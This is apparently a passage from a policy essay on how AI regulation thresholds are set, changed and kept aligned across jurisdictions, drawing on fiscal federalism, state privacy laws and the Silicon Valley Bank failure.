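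The best argument for separate thresholds is that they limit the damage if one is set badly. Suppose each of three legislatures has a 30% chance of setting its threshold too high to cover a certain dangerous developer. If they choose independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If two copy the first, it is 30%. But independence also makes it more likely that some developers will face unnecessary rules. If each legislature has a 30% chance of setting its threshold needlessly low, the chance that at least one does so is 66%, and the developers it covers have to comply. Real legislatures read the same reports and hear from the same lobbyists, so their mistakes would be less independent than in this example. Still, failing to prevent a catastrophe is far worse than requiring some unnecessary paperwork, which favours some variety.

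### Oates's argument and its exception

The economist Wallace Oates made the standard case for local choice in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. Under his decentralisation theorem, letting each area choose its own level of a public service is at least as good as imposing one level on all of them, provided that the service benefits only the people of that area and a central government cannot provide it more cheaply.

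Suppose two states are considering an audit requirement that would cost $5 million a year in each. Audits are worth $8 million a year to the first state's residents and $2 million to the second's. If each state decides for itself, only the first requires audits, for a net gain of $3 million a year. Requiring audits in both states would bring $10 million in benefits for $10 million in costs, and requiring them in neither would bring no benefits or costs, so local choice is $3 million a year better than either uniform rule.

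The exception is when benefits cross borders. If audits in the second state would also give people in the first $4 million worth of protection, the audits are worth $6 million in total. The second state ought to require them, but it won't, because its own residents get only $2 million of that benefit. The uniform requirement now has a net benefit of $4 million, compared with $3 million under local choice.

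AI catastrophes fall under the exception because an exempt developer can cause harm anywhere. But the exception is a stronger argument for making decisions nationally or internationally than for a uniform threshold, since a central authority can also set different rules for different places or pay local governments to do more.

AI also differs from Oates's examples because one jurisdiction's rule can protect everyone. When California makes a developer publish a safety framework, people in Ohio can read it too. If the two states in the example regulate the same developer, the first state's audit already protects the second, so another audit adds little. The danger of too little regulation then comes mainly from developers that no strict jurisdiction can reach, such as foreign companies and laboratories that don't release their models.

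Oates's main argument still applies to how governments administer the rules. Which office receives incident reports, how it pays its staff and how employment law protects whistleblowers all depend on local institutions, and a mistake in one state does little harm in another.

### What state privacy laws do

About 20 American states have general privacy laws, and most apply to a business only if it handles the personal data of a minimum number of the state's residents. Legislators often chose a lower number in smaller states.

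| State | Residents whose data brings a business into scope | Approximate share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Tennessee | 175,000 | 2.4% |
| Maryland | 35,000 | 0.6% |
| Delaware | 35,000 | 3.3% |
| Connecticut | 100,000 at first, 35,000 since July 2026 | 2.7%, then 1% |
| Montana | 50,000 at first, 25,000 since October 2025 | 4.4%, then 2.2% |

The table leaves out extra tests, such as Tennessee's minimum revenue of $25 million and the lower numbers that many states apply to businesses that sell data. The thresholds scale only roughly with population. Maryland has about six times Delaware's population but uses the same number. Montana's original threshold was half of Virginia's, yet a business needed data on about one Montanan in 23 to reach it, compared with one Virginian in 88. Montana and Connecticut have since lowered their thresholds, which they could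 do without waiting for other states.

Texas and Nebraska exempt from their privacy laws any business that counts as small under the federal Small Business Administration's definitions, although it still needs consent to sell sensitive data. The limits vary by industry. In 2023, a software publisher counted as small with up to $47 million in annual receipts, while some manufacturers counted as small with up to 1,500 staff. Using the federal definitions saves a state the work of keeping its own number current, and states that use the same definition stay aligned when it changes. But the agency wrote the definitions to decide who qualifies for federal loans and contracts. If it raises a limit so that more firms can get loans, it also exempts more firms from Texas's privacy law without a vote by the state's legislature.

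Scaling a threshold to a state's population makes sense for privacy, because the law protects the state's own residents and a business that holds data on few of them can harm only a few. This is close to the case Oates had in mind. The number of users a developer has in Delaware has almost no bearing on whether its model could help someone build a weapon, so small states have no similar reason to set their own AI thresholds.

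### Silicon Valley Bank

American banking offers an example of a single national threshold that was later raised. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised that threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve did so in 2019, creating four categories of increasingly strict rules.

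Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Much of its money came from technology companies with deposits above the insurance limit, and it had invested heavily in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion. Managers expected withdrawals of another $100 billion the next day, when California's regulator closed the bank.

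The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review seven weeks later. In his cover letter, Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, listed the bank's mismanagement first, then supervisors' failure to act forcefully enough. The review also worked out which rules the bank would have faced without the 2018 law and the regulations that followed it.

| Rule | As it applied before the failure | Without the 2018 and 2019 changes |
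|---|---|---|
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | Due in 2024 | 2020, then every year |
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals | Not yet required; the bank would have met the reduced version due in late 2023 | Full version required; the bank had about 91% of the minimum in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
| Losses on bonds that the bank might sell | Left out of its capital | Counted, which would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% |

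The shortfall in liquid assets was about $14 billion in February 2023, a tenth of the $140 billion that depositors had withdrawn or were about to withdraw. Holding that much more would not have stopped the run once it began. The stricter rules might have helped earlier, by making managers and supervisors face the problem in 2020 or 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

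Raising the asset threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion delayed Silicon Valley Bank's stress tests, but the bank escaped the full liquidity rule because a separate foreign-exposure test had been removed. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the full rule had applied only to groups with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. The bank was always below the first figure but passed the second in 2020. The review adds that if the test had remained, the bank might have kept its foreign business below $10 billion to avoid the rule, much as French employers kept their declared headcount at 49.

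Others dispute how much the 2018 law mattered. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but names inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises as the third cause. In May 2023 a witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors already had considerable powers and needed to use them on the risks that cause banks to fail.

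The argument resumed in 2026, when Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, hired the consulting firm Starling to review the failure again. In a February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators replied that several official reviews had already found deregulation to be a key contributor. A June letter from the committee alleged a conflict of interest because Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision when the rules changed, had ties to Starling.

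Bowman announced the preliminary findings in September without releasing the full report. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay to a risk-averse culture and confusion over who could decide, rather than to the 2018 changes or any directive from Quarles. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history".

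The two reviews contradict each other about why supervisors were slow. The 2023 review found that they held back partly because policymakers did not want large-bank standards applied early to smaller banks. Even if Starling's finding is right, the 2018 and 2019 changes still exempted the bank from several rules, including one it would have failed. A fair reading is that the higher threshold removed some safeguards that might have helped, but poor management and slow supervision caused more of the damage.

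For AI, the more useful lesson may be about speed. The bank tripled in size in two years, and the rules then gave it long transition periods. Supervisors kept the good ratings it had earned as a smaller bank, which made later downgrades harder. An AI developer can grow faster than that, and the states' calendar-year rule can likewise delay its heavier duties. The Federal Reserve had the power to apply more of the stricter standards to banks above $100 billion but chose not to. Similarly, the European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 operations will help only to the extent that the Commission is willing to use it.

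### Who can change an AI threshold

California's legislators have given officials less power to update the threshold with each version of the law. *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. As it stood in July 2025, SB 53 gave a similar but more limited power to the Attorney General. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, if the Attorney General found that less wealthy developers, or those well behind the frontier, could pose substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the legislature a proposal and could not regulate them itself. CSIS compares this to the European power of designation, which overstates what the Attorney General could have done without the legislature.

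Legislators removed even that power in September. The Department of Technology now makes recommendations instead, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the department may also recommend definitions based on capability.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* calls for definitions that cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and developers who are at the frontier. If the compute used to train the leading models rises from 10^27 to 10^28 operations, a department following that wording would recommend a higher threshold, even if models at 10^26 had become more dangerous. The legislature would then have to pass a bill to change the threshold, and bills normally take effect the following January. A recommendation made at the start of 2027 would change the law in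 2028 at the earliest, unless two-thirds of each house voted for the bill to take effect sooner. By 2028, the compute needed for a given capability could have fallen another tenfold.

New York's regulator can write rules to implement the state's act and can add reporting and publication requirements. Morrison Foerster calls this authority broad, but it does not extend to the thresholds, which the legislature wrote into the act's definitions. The regulator therefore cannot extend the act to companies that fall below them.

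The EU has the most flexible arrangement. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, or add other indicators, as algorithms and hardware improve. It does this through a delegated act, which is a regulation the Commission adopts under powers the original law gives it. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, and either can extend that period to six. The Commission can change the figures in its guidelines, such as the one-third rule for modified models, without anyone else's approval.

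Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. The official must consider gains in algorithms and hardware, which are reasons to lower the compute threshold, but has to determine only "whether an increase is warranted".

| Law | Who can change the numbers | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
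| California | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | Either | Advice every year from January 2027 |
| New York | Legislature, after advice from the regulator | Either | Advice every year from January 2028 |
| Illinois | Legislature, after advice from the emergency management agency | Either | Advice every year from January 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Either | Whenever necessary |
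| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Commerce Department official | Up only; Congress would have to lower them | Review at least every two years; changes take effect after 180 days or more |

A rule that lets officials raise a threshold but not lower it has some advantages. Lowering a threshold imposes duties and possible fines on companies that had none, and many people would want elected legislators to make that decision, whereas raising one only releases companies from duties. Small developers could also plan a training run without worrying that an official might lower the threshold enough to cover them.

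The drawback is that mistakes that leave the threshold too high will accumulate, because the official cannot reverse them. If the official raises the compute threshold to 10^27 operations and a year later a new method trains equally capable models with less compute, only an act of Congress can lower the threshold again. A better compromise would let the official lower a threshold for, say, 18 months, after which the change would lapse unless Congress confirmed it.

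### How identical thresholds drift apart

Thresholds that start out the same in two jurisdictions can diverge if only one is adjusted for inflation. California's and Utah's general privacy laws both began with a revenue threshold of $25 million. California adjusts its figure for inflation and raised it to $26.625 million in January 2025, while Utah's remains at $25 million.

The same could happen to the $500 million threshold in the frontier laws, none of which index it. If one state began to raise it by 3% a year for inflation, its threshold after t years would be

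$500 million × 1.03^t

The indexed threshold would be $580 million after five years and $672 million after ten. In the other states, the threshold would still be $500 million, which after ten years would be worth only $372 million in today's money. A company with $450 million in revenue that grew only with inflation would pass the fixed threshold in about three and a half years but never pass the indexed one.

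Compute thresholds could drift apart much faster, because legislatures might index them to opposite trends. Suppose three jurisdictions start at 10^26 operations. The first never changes its number. The second raises its number in line with frontier training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year. The third tries to keep covering the same level of capability, so it divides its number by three each year, a fairly low estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach that level falls.

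| Years after enactment | Fixed | Follows the frontier | Follows a constant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The gap between the last two columns grows fifteenfold a year, to more than 3,000-fold after three years. Over the same period, 3% annual inflation would separate the two revenue thresholds by only 9%.

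No government is likely to follow either rule so mechanically, but the laws give officials different aims. California's department has to keep up with the frontier, while the federal official would have to cover developers that present catastrophic risk. Both could do their jobs well and still recommend very different numbers. Jurisdictions that want to keep a shared threshold therefore need to agree on what it should track, which is harder to negotiate than copying a number. California's duty to align with federal definitions would help only partly, because it binds the department's recommendations and not the legislature.

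### Shared definitions with local choices

A middle design uses the same definitions and measurements everywhere but lets each jurisdiction set either its own duties or its own threshold numbers.

The three states already have something like the first version, with shared thresholds and some duties of their own. Morrison Foerster finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, so developers can reuse most of their work while each state tries new duties. The weakness is that one threshold has to suit duties with very different costs, including Illinois's audits.

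Even copied definitions differ slightly. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill omits the words "has used, or intends to use", which in California and New York help to keep a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's large model out of scope. The same start-up could therefore have different duties in Illinois, although all three states use the same numerical thresholds.

In the second version, jurisdictions agree on how to count compute but set their own thresholds. They would settle which stages of training to include, how to treat synthetic data, what margin of error to allow and whose compute counts when one company modifies another's model. A developer would make one calculation and compare the result with a published list of thresholds. In the earlier five-jurisdiction example, finding out whether each law applied cost $100,000 a year with different thresholds and $20,000 with a shared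 one. If the common calculation costs $20,000 and each of the four extra comparisons costs $1,000, the total is $24,000, which achieves 95% of the saving from a shared threshold.

This version also makes drift less harmful. Developer E would know the figure for its 5 × 10^25 model, so it could see at once how a change in California's threshold affected it. If developers also filed their figures in a common register, a state with a high threshold would know which companies were just below it. The register would need a low entry point, perhaps 10^25 operations, and each filing should be no longer than a page.

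The main objection to local thresholds is that they let the strictest jurisdiction decide for everyone. If one state chose 10^23 operations, thousands of small companies that sell online might have to comply with its law, wherever they were based. Jurisdictions could prevent this by agreeing on a lower limit for thresholds as well as an upper one, for example 10^25 and 10^26. These limits would also go out of date. A state that started at 10^26 and lowered its threshold threefold a year would reach the lower limit in just over two years, so the agreement would need a review at least that often.

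Someone would also have to maintain the common definitions. If each legislature wrote them into its own statute, every correction would need several votes, as the states found with the 200-transaction test in sales tax. Legislatures could instead refer to a technical standard that a body such as CAISI keeps up to date, much as Texas law refers to the federal definition of a small business. But courts in some states object when a legislature adopts another body's future changes in advance, and the EU is unlikely to let an American agency decide what its law covers. American states therefore seem able to agree on a common counting method fairly soon, but with the EU the realistic aim is a published conversion between two methods.
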